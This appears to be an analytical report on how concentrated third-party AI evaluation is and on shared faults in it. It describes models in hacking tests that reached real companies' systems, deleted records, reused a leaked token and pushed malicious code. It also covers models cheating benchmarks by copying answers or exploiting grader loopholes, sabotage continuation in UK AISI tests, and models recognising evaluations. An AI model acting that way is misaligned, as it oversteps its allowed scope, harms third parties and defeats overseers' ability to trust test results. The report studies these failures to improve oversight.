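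However, the UK AISI case may be a second, smaller shared failure. UK AISI ran one kind of test on models from two developers, and models from both overstepped. The instructions listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't specify what they were allowed to do on the internet. UK AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. If a clear rule would have prevented both models' actions, the case passes the counterfactual test, with UK AISI's instructions as the shared cause.

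A rule probably wouldn't have been enough. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from the Irregular incident and inserted a reminder to stay within scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. A rule at the start of a test that lasts for hours would presumably have become less effective too.

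In the UK AISI incident, misbehavior by another developer's model also made one of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions possible. That model had left an access token in public view, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused it.

The practice of testing very capable models with their safeguards off could be seen as a single cause of all three cases, but it isn't a specific fault that somebody could have corrected while continuing to test. A ban on internet access would have covered the Irregular and UK AISI cases, but not the Hugging Face case, where the environment was already supposed to be offline.

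Other evaluators may have avoided such incidents. METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking third parties.

### What remains unknown

Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate its four incidents independently. Their agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. On September 9, Anthropic announced an initial term of eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

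Two other publications about METR are easy to confuse with this investigation, but neither gives a verdict on what happened at Irregular. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a broader arrangement for safety reviews in mid-October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed a few days later. METR described this review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on an internal Anthropic document.

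Irregular promised a white paper on how to run hacking tests safely, including when models should have internet access. The paper was still at the planning stage when the company published its account of the incidents, and it is unclear whether it has been published since.

It's also unclear which developers ran the same exercise. Irregular writes that the incident in which a fictional target shared its name with something real involved "a few" of its customers, so at least some of them did. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's descriptions all mention such a target. Meta's case may or may not have been the same. If all four ran one exercise, replacing it for each client would have contained much of the damage, but if they ran different exercises on the same infrastructure, new exercises would have inherited the open connection.

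More than four developers may have been affected. Irregular says it waited for "all relevant customers" to comment before publishing its report, which suggests the list is complete. But its audit was still going on at the time, and the company had already shown in August that it would not volunteer a name.

None of the companies has explained how its contract with Irregular divided responsibility. Without the contracts, an outsider can't tell who had to check the connection and monitor the runs, or who must compensate a company whose user records a model deleted. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but that does not settle who is legally liable. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when Martin asked whether any victims were considering legal action, or whether the police had been in touch about possible computer crimes.

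## How few evaluators there are, and why developers share them

Irregular's mistake affected four developers because all four were its customers. If another evaluator makes a mistake, the number of developers it could affect depends on how many use that evaluator, and for what. Outsiders have to work this out from system cards, evaluators' reports and news coverage.

### Who tests whom

The table lists organisations that tested frontier developers' models in 2026 or supplied tests that the developers ran themselves. "Loss of control" covers the worries that a model might act against its developer's wishes or automate AI research faster than people can supervise it.

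| Organisation | Risk area | Developers known to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Cyber | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| UK AISI | Cyber, loss of control | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Gray Swan | Cyber (safeguards, hidden malicious instructions) | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs | Cyber (safeguards) | Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Biological | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Dyno Therapeutics | Biological | Anthropic, OpenAI |
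| Deloitte, Signature Science, Frontier Design Group | Biological | Anthropic |
| Gryphon Scientific, Velocity Bio | Biological | OpenAI |
| METR | Loss of control | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control | OpenAI |

Most of these names appear in two documents: the system card that Anthropic published in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later. Anthropic says UK AISI also ran hacking tests on Claude Opus 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), shows that the Mythos 5.2 card has separate parts on METR's and UK AISI's work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes how UK AISI and Apollo Research tested that model's behaviour.

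Google and Meta appear in the client lists only because the 2026 incidents revealed them as Irregular's customers, though METR names both as past partners. xAI doesn't appear at all, but that isn't evidence that it tests alone. The lists therefore show only the minimum number of developers that each evaluator works with.

Few of the fourteen organisations could stand in for one another. A company that predicts how viral shells assemble can't replace one that runs a simulated corporate network. Some kinds of testing have more evaluators than others. For example, three firms separately attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards: Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on it, 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts, and Gray Swan used an automated attacker on tasks it had designed itself.

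Some organisations supply a test without running it. SecureBio, for example, wrote an exam on troubleshooting virology experiments, which Anthropic and OpenAI each gave to their own models. A wrong answer key would affect both companies' results, but an open internet connection at SecureBio would not, because the exam isn't run there. Developers had begun sharing this exam earlier. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found different developers using variants of it.

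Developers can share a test even without an outside evaluator. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped a team at UC Berkeley build ExploitGym, a public collection of 869 real software flaws that models try to exploit.

### How to measure the concentration

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000. If four evaluators each did a quarter of the work, the index would be 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one did 70% and the others 10% each, it would be 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200.

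Outsiders can't calculate the index for AI evaluation because the contracts are private. It is also unclear whether shares should be measured by revenue, test runs or something else. METR evaluated at least four Anthropic releases between June and November, but its agreements for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 were unpaid, so its share of the work on those two would be zero by revenue. Irregular would have by far the largest share by number of test runs, since its typical job involves thousands of simulations.

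Even with perfect data, a concentration index for the whole field would not show how many developers one evaluator's mistake can reach, which matters most here. With six developers and three evaluators that each do a third of all the testing, the index is about 3,333 (3 × 33.3²) however the evaluators divide the work. But a mistake in a hacking environment can reach only two developers if each evaluator tests two developers for every risk, and all six if each evaluator tests every developer for one risk.

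AI evaluation looks more like the arrangement with specialists, so the better measure is client overlap within one risk area, the number of developers that depend on the same evaluator, tool or test. At least four developers depend on Irregular for hacking tests. SecureBio and Dyno each have at least two developers as clients for biology, as do METR and UK AISI for loss of control.

Client overlap is practical to measure because it requires knowing only which evaluators each developer uses. But it is crude, because it gives a test that decides whether a model launches the same weight as one reported in a paragraph of an appendix.

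### When the tester also investigates

METR tests models before release and investigates incidents afterwards. It investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), and Anthropic has commissioned it to investigate the four incidents from Anthropic's own hacking tests. One of the models in those incidents was Mythos 5, which METR had evaluated in June (METR, 2026).

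That evaluation assessed whether Mythos 5 could automate research, so METR is not reviewing its own work on containment. But an investigator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is investigating. And if METR misunderstands how Claude models behave, the mistake could affect both its evaluations and its investigation.

The double role also has advantages. METR already knows the models and the company, so it needed less time than a new evaluator would have to learn what to ask for. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Irregular's case is more awkward because it investigated its own mistake.

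### Why there are so few

Good tests take a long time to build and need experts, who are scarce. Virologists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote and reviewed the 322 questions in SecureBio's exam, and 36 virology experts then took it to set a benchmark for a good human score. Dyno has been giving its RNA design challenge to leading specialists in machine learning for biology since 2018, and can compare a model's results with those of 57 people. Even if a new competitor hired biologists, it couldn't quickly collect eight years of human results.

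Models also become too capable for existing tests to measure. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that it would have to build harder tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws, two of the three categories it describes. Those tests can no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger model. An evaluator therefore has to keep paying for new tests to stay useful.

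Building a test can be expensive. One tester told Axios in July that to measure whether models can exploit serious unpublished flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws. Each one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. ExploitBench, one of the tests Anthropic uses, contains 41 known flaws. At those prices, a version with 41 unpublished flaws would cost about $2 million to $4 million, and each flaw would lose its value once somebody fixed it. An AI company dismissed the tester's concern, suggesting that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

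Security requirements shorten the list further, because a developer has to vet every additional tester. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes how developers' security concerns make them hesitant to grant the deep access that evaluators need. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra and tightened access to them.

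Developers also decide which evaluators get access to their models. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Developers have little reason to give access to evaluators without a track record, which newcomers can't build until they get access.

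METR's work with Anthropic illustrates how an established evaluator gains an advantage over newcomers. In June it had API access to Mythos 5 and a little extra information from the company, and by September it was getting considerably more. In October it published a review of an internal risk report, under terms that let Anthropic veto the entire review. Jurkovic and colleagues noted that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they expected different terms in future. METR's November assessment drew on much more internal information. Anthropic could still redact confidential material from it, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A rival starting now would presumably get the access METR had in June, or less.

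### What sharing buys

When developers use the same test, outsiders can compare their models. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on SecureBio's virology exam and GPT-6 Astra scored 56%, compared with an average of 22% for human experts. If each company had written its own exam, the scores would be little help in judging which model knew more virology.

Sharing the questions is not quite enough to make scores comparable, however. When Anthropic updated its version of the exam to suit newer models, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, so the two swapped places. Both changes are larger than the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Astra. OpenAI's treatment of refusals matters even more, because Astra's score rises to 63% if they count as successes. The companies also use different thresholds. Anthropic considers a result notable once it matches the average expert, while OpenAI's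 threshold is 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score.

An evaluator that runs the same test on every developer's models can avoid most of these problems by using one harness and one scoring rule. METR had results for both Mythos 5.1 and public models, so it could report that Mythos 5.1 generally outperformed them on its tasks.

Sharing also spreads the cost. Five developers that jointly paid for the 41 unpublished flaws would pay roughly $400,000 to $800,000 each.

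Another argument for sharing evaluators is that fewer organisations then hold sensitive material. This is convincing for the tests themselves, because every separate biology evaluator would need its own set of questions about handling dangerous viruses, and each additional set could be stolen.

The argument is weaker for access to the models. A thief who breaks into a shared evaluator can reach every client's unprotected model, so thefts, like errors, can affect several clients at once. Sharing reduces the risk only if the shared evaluator guards its access better than separate evaluators would. That is plausible if five clients pay for its security, but less plausible if the evaluator is a small non-profit that charges nothing.

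Evaluators also learn from seeing many models. An unnamed Anthropic partner tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox (a sealed-off test computer) and let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that fetched files from outside the sandbox. The partner then investigated and found that the older Fable 5 had used the same method. Anthropic's internal evaluations had caught neither case. If the partner has other clients, it can also search their runs for this method, which no single developer could do.

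Finally, one repair protects every client, as it did when Irregular sealed its environment.

### Shared money and staff

An open internet connection is an accident, but evaluators might also share a bias because they rely on the same donors, hire from the same companies or hold the same beliefs. This bias is harder to fix than a shared error. An engineer can find and correct a bad firewall rule, but an assessor who gives a developer the benefit of the doubt has made no identifiable mistake, and rerunning the test won't reveal one.

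Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, directs this criticism at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. In an open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies, the Forum had demanded, among other things, that the companies rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's own members meet that standard.

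Bak-Coleman's argument starts from the claim that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators. Much of this money is associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put large sums into reducing the risk of human extinction. Bak-Coleman allows for a few exceptions among the members, such as CDT.

Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked for a grant-maker and for research groups that effective altruists fund, and now runs Guidelight, a Forum member. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

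Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to the field as a whole. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote it for conflicts of interest among staff working on a particular assessment. If the companies were BP and Shell, and charities funded by their investors paid the environmental inspectors, few people would call those inspectors independent.

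METR had answered part of this two months earlier, when similar complaints were circulating in Washington, by telling Curi that it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials also said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of the developers are well suited to judging what models can do.

Curi's most pointed example is the Hugging Face investigation. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

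METR's funding rule addresses the simplest concern, that a developer could buy a good result. Credit rating agencies face this problem directly because the companies they rate pay them. But Bak-Coleman objects to donations from people who own shares in AI companies, which METR's rule doesn't cover. These ties exist because the field is small, but they can still do harm.

However, Bak-Coleman gives no example of these ties changing a finding. The post doesn't need one, because it is explicitly about structure and public trust rather than anybody's intentions. But even if all of it is right, it shows only that evaluators could be biased together, not that they are.

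The direction of the bias is also unclear. Donors who fear extinction might prefer evaluators that find danger, while an evaluator's employee who hopes to work at an AI company has a reason not to find too much. These pressures might partly cancel out on the most prominent risks, but they would not correct a shared neglect of harms that interest neither the donors nor the companies.

Developers also have influence over evaluators because they control access to unreleased models. METR can refuse Anthropic's fees, but it can't evaluate an unreleased Claude model without Anthropic's permission. Any evaluator that wants early access needs the developer's permission, whoever its donors are.

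### How much depends on the results

A shared mistake in outside evaluations matters much more when people rely on them. In its launch decisions, Anthropic gives them much more weight for some risks than for others.

METR's work carries little weight in Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls below its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic bases that conclusion on its own staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures of the pace of progress. METR's work was consistent with the conclusion, but the stated reasoning would hold without it.

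Outside tests matter more for biological weapons. To judge whether a model could help develop a new kind of weapon, Anthropic uses expert panels, a planning exercise and two automated tests, both of which came from its partnership with Dyno. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach OpenAI's highest biological risk level because the model scored below the threshold on all four current tests for that level. Dyno developed one of the four, in which models predict how well variants of a virus's shell will package. Anthropic also tests this ability. Astra scored 0.528 on OpenAI's version, not far below the threshold of 0.600.

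The law leaves developers a lot of discretion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. The code still has some effect, since Anthropic wrote its compliance framework partly to meet it and a Californian law on frontier AI.

The White House's framework is voluntary. An official told Curi that the leading companies understand what it requires and need to agree on what they want. OpenAI has proposed a scheme for reporting incidents, also voluntary, with outside auditors for the more complex ones. Henry Papadatos, director of the safety organisation SaferAI, welcomed such efforts but objected that they are "only based on their goodwill".

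*Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Not all evaluators want their results treated as safety certificates. The UK AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for an evaluation to assure anyone that a system is safe.

Developers often do not visibly respond even when evaluators find something wrong. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, it classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards.

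Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard that it attributed to the finding. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

These figures probably understate what developers do in response to findings. A developer that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. Developers may also fix some problems during confidential testing before release, and those findings might never appear in a public report.

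Shared errors can still be dangerous even though the study found that developers ignore much of what evaluators tell them. The study measured how developers respond to bad news, whereas a developer can rely on a false pass without changing anything, by going ahead with the launch and citing the result.

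## Shared faults that give wrong results unnoticed

Unlike a break-in, a wrong test score leaves no evidence outside the test. When models entered real companies' systems in 2026, investigators could work out months later what had happened because the models had left traces, such as a deleted account and entries in other people's logs. A wrong score appears in a system card among correct ones and does no harm until someone relies on it.

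Comparing results across developers doesn't reveal a fault they all share, because the matching scores look like confirmation. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) recommends a second look at any suspiciously high score on a hard task. But on a test of a dangerous ability, a low score is good news for the developer, so people seldom recheck it.

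On such a test, a score that is too high is a false alarm, which may delay the developer or lead it to add unnecessary safeguards. A score that is too low can result in a false pass. Separate evaluators can still share software, questions and habits, and a fault in any of these can make scores too high or too low.

| What evaluators share | Example of a fault | Effect on the measured danger |
|---|---|---|
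| Harness | It cuts off long outputs, so the model never sees a password it needs | Too low for every model that gets that far |
| Public benchmark | The answers are online or in the training data | Too high for models that look them up or remember them |
| Public benchmark | A task is impossible | Too low for every model |
| AI grader | It overlooks some dangerous answers | Too low for every model |
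| Elicitation habits | Runs stop too early | Too low, especially for models that need many steps |
| Style of test scenario | Models can tell that it is a test | Probably too low, but sometimes too high |

### The software that runs the tests

The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a toolkit for building and running evaluations. In June 2026 it began releasing other parts of the research software behind its own tests. Small evaluators can save a lot of engineering by using these tools, but a bug in a popular toolkit can affect organisations that have never dealt with each other.

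Suppose a harness shows the model only the first 10,000 characters of each command's output, and the password for the next machine comes after that. Every model that reaches this step fails. The bug doesn't affect the scores of weak models that never get there, so the evaluator underestimates the strongest models most. The evaluator sees strong and weak models stuck at similar scores and may conclude that the task is hard rather than broken.

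Similar setup faults do happen. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. If the model had given up, it would have scored zero, and the score would not have shown whether the model or the task was at fault. According to IT Brief UK, some runs of the institute's July challenge, which models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took, also had configuration errors that may have made the task harder.

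Outside evaluators also use developers' own tools. The UK AI Security Institute built some of its alignment tests on Petri, a free tool from Anthropic, so a flaw in Petri could affect both Anthropic's tests and the outside check on them. But the institute added a more realistic simulation of a coding assistant working inside an AI company, and models then suspected a test substantially less often than with Petri alone.

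### Answers within the model's reach

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's counterpart to UK AISI. Its tests include Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions between human hackers. CAISI discovered that models had found a solution to one task in a configuration file, where somebody had left it by accident.

In late 2025 CAISI published a wider review of cheating in its old test logs. An AI tool searched the transcripts, and people checked each successful case it found. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding the answer online, and its predecessor o3 did so once. No other model succeeded that way. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, o3 copied the official repair from a newer version of the software in 2 of 498 tasks. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed 5 tasks by satisfying the tests without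 properly fixing the problem, which raised its score by about one percentage point.

Those effects are small, but others have found larger ones. NIST's *Background* to the review reports that the evaluator Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

A leaked answer raises the scores only of models that find and use it. NIST points out that this penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions. Unlike an impossible task, a leaked answer can therefore change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

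The best-known case of 2026 involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In August, the US testing firm Frontier Security reported that the model had fetched the answer to a UK AISI hacking benchmark instead of solving the task. The test network blocked most of the web but allowed certain sites for installing software, including the code-sharing site GitHub. Kimi K3 checked which sites it could reach, copied the benchmark's public repository from GitHub and read the solution. ComplexDiscovery classes this as a failure of benchmark integrity rather than an escape.

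How many other results are wrong for the same reason depends on where the fault lay. According to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, UK AISI replied that the test environment was set up improperly. If the mistake was in Frontier Security's own network settings, it affected only that firm's tests. But the answers were in a public repository, so anyone who runs the benchmark and leaves GitHub reachable has the same problem. Paganini suspects that other models are already using such routes unnoticed, and that published pass rates may partly measure network settings. CAISI's logs show that this is possible, though four successes on Cybench aren't evidence that it is common.

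The episode also shows how a spoiled test can mislead people about a model. Yaron Singer, the head of Frontier Security, said Kimi K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model" (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). But copying an answer key is poor evidence of hacking skill, and a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had found that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on preliminary hacking tests.

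Leaked answers mostly cause false alarms, but they could contribute to a false pass if a developer argues that its new model is no more dangerous than models already on sale. If leaked answers inflated the older models' scores and the new model was tested after the leak was closed, the new model would look safer by comparison than it is.

UK AISI guards against copied answers by having people review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Every model it checked for cheating had attempted it at least some of the time. Asking the models is no substitute for this review, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

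### SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with two opposite errors

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software. The model reads a description and writes a repair, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers routinely reported scores on it when they launched new models. The benchmark also matters for safety, because OpenAI tracks autonomous programming ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

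OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

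These flaws lower every developer's score. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Someone who saw progress slow near 80% could easily have mistaken the limit of the test for a limit of the models.

The second error raises scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recall details of some tasks or their official solutions, which means this material was in their training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points of its score. In one of them, the model's reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a parameter that the hidden tests required.

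The two errors partly cancel out, so a score can look plausible even when both affect it. Comparing developers wouldn't have exposed either error, because all their models were scored on the same flawed tests, and models from all three companies OpenAI examined had been exposed to some of the answers. Three experts reviewed each task before publication, but OpenAI didn't stop reporting the scores until 18 months later.

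OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and had to retract that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks out of 731, which leaves 482 sound ones. But frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those passes must have been on tasks the reviewers considered broken. Some of the broken tests were so lenient that they accepted incomplete repairs, while others were so strict that a model would have had to guess or remember what they required.

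Nobody has shown that either benchmark led a developer to release an unsafe model. But OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

### Graders that miss dangerous answers

An automatic grader can score thousands of runs for several developers, so a loophole in it can distort all their results. In CVE-Bench, a model must attack a server through a particular known flaw, and a program checks whether the attack had the expected effect. In one task, the server was supposed to stop responding. GPT-4o made it stop by sending it an endless stream of random data, and the program counted this as a success although the model had never used the flaw.

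CAISI found successes of this kind by Claude Opus 4 and several OpenAI models on its 15-task version of CVE-Bench. Several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks. This is good evidence that one scoring fault can distort more than one developer's results, and here it made their models look more dangerous than they were. CVE-Bench's developers have since released an update that closes loopholes for everyone who adopts it.

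In many safety tests, one AI model judges whether another's answer is dangerous, because the test has no flag to capture or server activity to check. A grader that is too lenient makes every model it grades look safer than it is.

Suppose three developers use the same AI grader, which marks 1,000 answers from each of their models and misses one dangerous answer in five.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
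|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| True danger rate | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| Dangerous answers the grader finds | 96 | 48 | 24 |
| Measured danger rate | 9.6% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

All three measured rates are a fifth too low. A's model still looks twice as dangerous as B's and four times as dangerous as C's, so the ranking is correct and doesn't reveal the mistake. But if the developers have agreed not to release a model with a danger rate above 5%, B's model passes when it should fail. The same would happen to any model with a true rate between 5% and 6.25% (5% ÷ 0.8). If all three models were in that range, they would all wrongly pass because of one grader's mistake.

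To find the fault, somebody has to read answers that the grader has cleared, because running the test again with more questions would only measure the same wrong rate more precisely. For A's model, 24 of the 904 cleared answers are dangerous, so a person who reads 100 of them at random has about a 94% chance of finding at least one. For C's model, only 6 of the 976 cleared answers are dangerous, so the chance is about 48%. The developer with the safest model is therefore the least likely to discover the fault, unless A finds it first and tells the others.

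The example assumes that the grader misses the same share of every model's dangerous answers. It might miss more of one model's dangerous answers, for instance because they are more technical, and then the ranking could change too.

The one-in-five rate is invented, but AI reviewers do miss things. CAISI warns that its cheating counts may leave out some cases, and UK AISI treats its own as minimum figures for the same reason. Anthropic's AI-run search in July missed the fourth incident in the Irregular case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in the broader search that followed, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged. Nobody could have read that many, so people have to check samples of an AI reviewer's work.

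### Tests that stop too early

To measure what a model can do, an evaluator has to choose instructions, tools and a budget that bring out its full ability. Specialists call this elicitation. If several evaluators use the same customary budget, they can all underestimate the same models without any of them making an obvious mistake.

When UK AISI gave models ten times as many tokens, their performance rose by up to 59%. An evaluator that used only the smaller budget would therefore have measured performance up to 37% lower than at the larger budget (1 − 1/1.59).

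A fixed token budget makes comparisons between models unreliable, because a model that uses more tokens at each step runs out sooner. In one set of hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. V4-Pro is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and the institute cautions that its setup probably slightly underestimates such models. The real gap may therefore be shorter than five months. A government that used the estimate to predict when dangerous abilities would become freely available could have less time than it thought.

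### Models that recognise the test

Behavioural evaluations measure how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it deceives its user or sabotages its work. They can give wrong results if a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, a problem that hacking and biology exams mostly don't have. Evaluators could write completely different scenarios and still share this problem if the model recognises all of them as tests.

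Models now often consider whether they are being tested. In testing for UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how often its behavior changed, because a model can suspect a test and still act as usual.

Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters, by examining signals inside the model and having an AI judge decide whether the suspicion had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the judge found such an influence in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way the choices changed, or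 by how much. Without this information, a reader of the system card can't tell how far to adjust the safety results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The error could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that believes it is being tested might become more careful, which would produce a false pass. It might also become reckless, as Mythos 5 did when it kept attacking a real company in one of Irregular's tests after deciding that everything was simulated.

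Sabotage tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much results can depend on the form of the test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. In a later round, the institute again found no unprompted sabotage, but it also gave models the chance to continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. An evaluator that tested only for unprompted sabotage would have found none by Mythos Preview. The institute can't rule out that models behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

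The same results can also support opposite conclusions. After Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code accepted into a real software project during UK AISI's July test, both Anthropic and the institute found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether this came from better training or from the newer models recognising the evaluation. Better training would mean that the risk has fallen, while recognition would mean that the tests have become less informative and the risk may not have changed.

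### Whether a false pass has led to unsafe releases

In the worst case, a shared test would wrongly pass models from several developers, who would then release them without adequate safeguards. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented such a case.

The documented errors are less serious or of a different kind. Leaked answers and the CVE-Bench loopholes made models look more capable. SWE-bench Verified's strict tests did make models look less capable, but no developer is known to have released an unsafe model because of them. UK AISI's impossible task could have contributed to a false pass, but there is no sign that anyone used it to clear a model. According to UK AISI, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also had serious problems with cheating, but that affected only one model.

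The closest example is Anthropic's change of mind after the 2026 break-ins. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying the incidents had made it less certain. Its earlier assessment had therefore been somewhat too confident, but that assessment was one company's overall judgement, not the result of a shared test.

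The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. UK AISI's assurance about undetected cheating covers scores that are too high, not scores that are too low. To discover a false pass, someone would have to retest the same model with a better method or trace real harm back to an ability the first test missed.

Ordinary use would probably expose some mistakes. If a test had missed a model's strong hacking ability, security researchers would soon notice it after release. They would be much less likely to notice that a model could help someone make a biological virus more dangerous, because few people could recognise such help, and anyone who wanted it would have no reason to report it. If the model were open-weight, like Kimi K3, its developer couldn't withdraw copies people had already downloaded.

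## Why a second evaluator may repeat the first one's mistake

A second organisation can test the same model to guard against a false pass, but two evaluators can make the same mistake even if they have never spoken to each other. If each evaluator misses a dangerous ability 1% of the time, both will miss it as little as 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%) if their mistakes are unrelated.

### The beta-factor model

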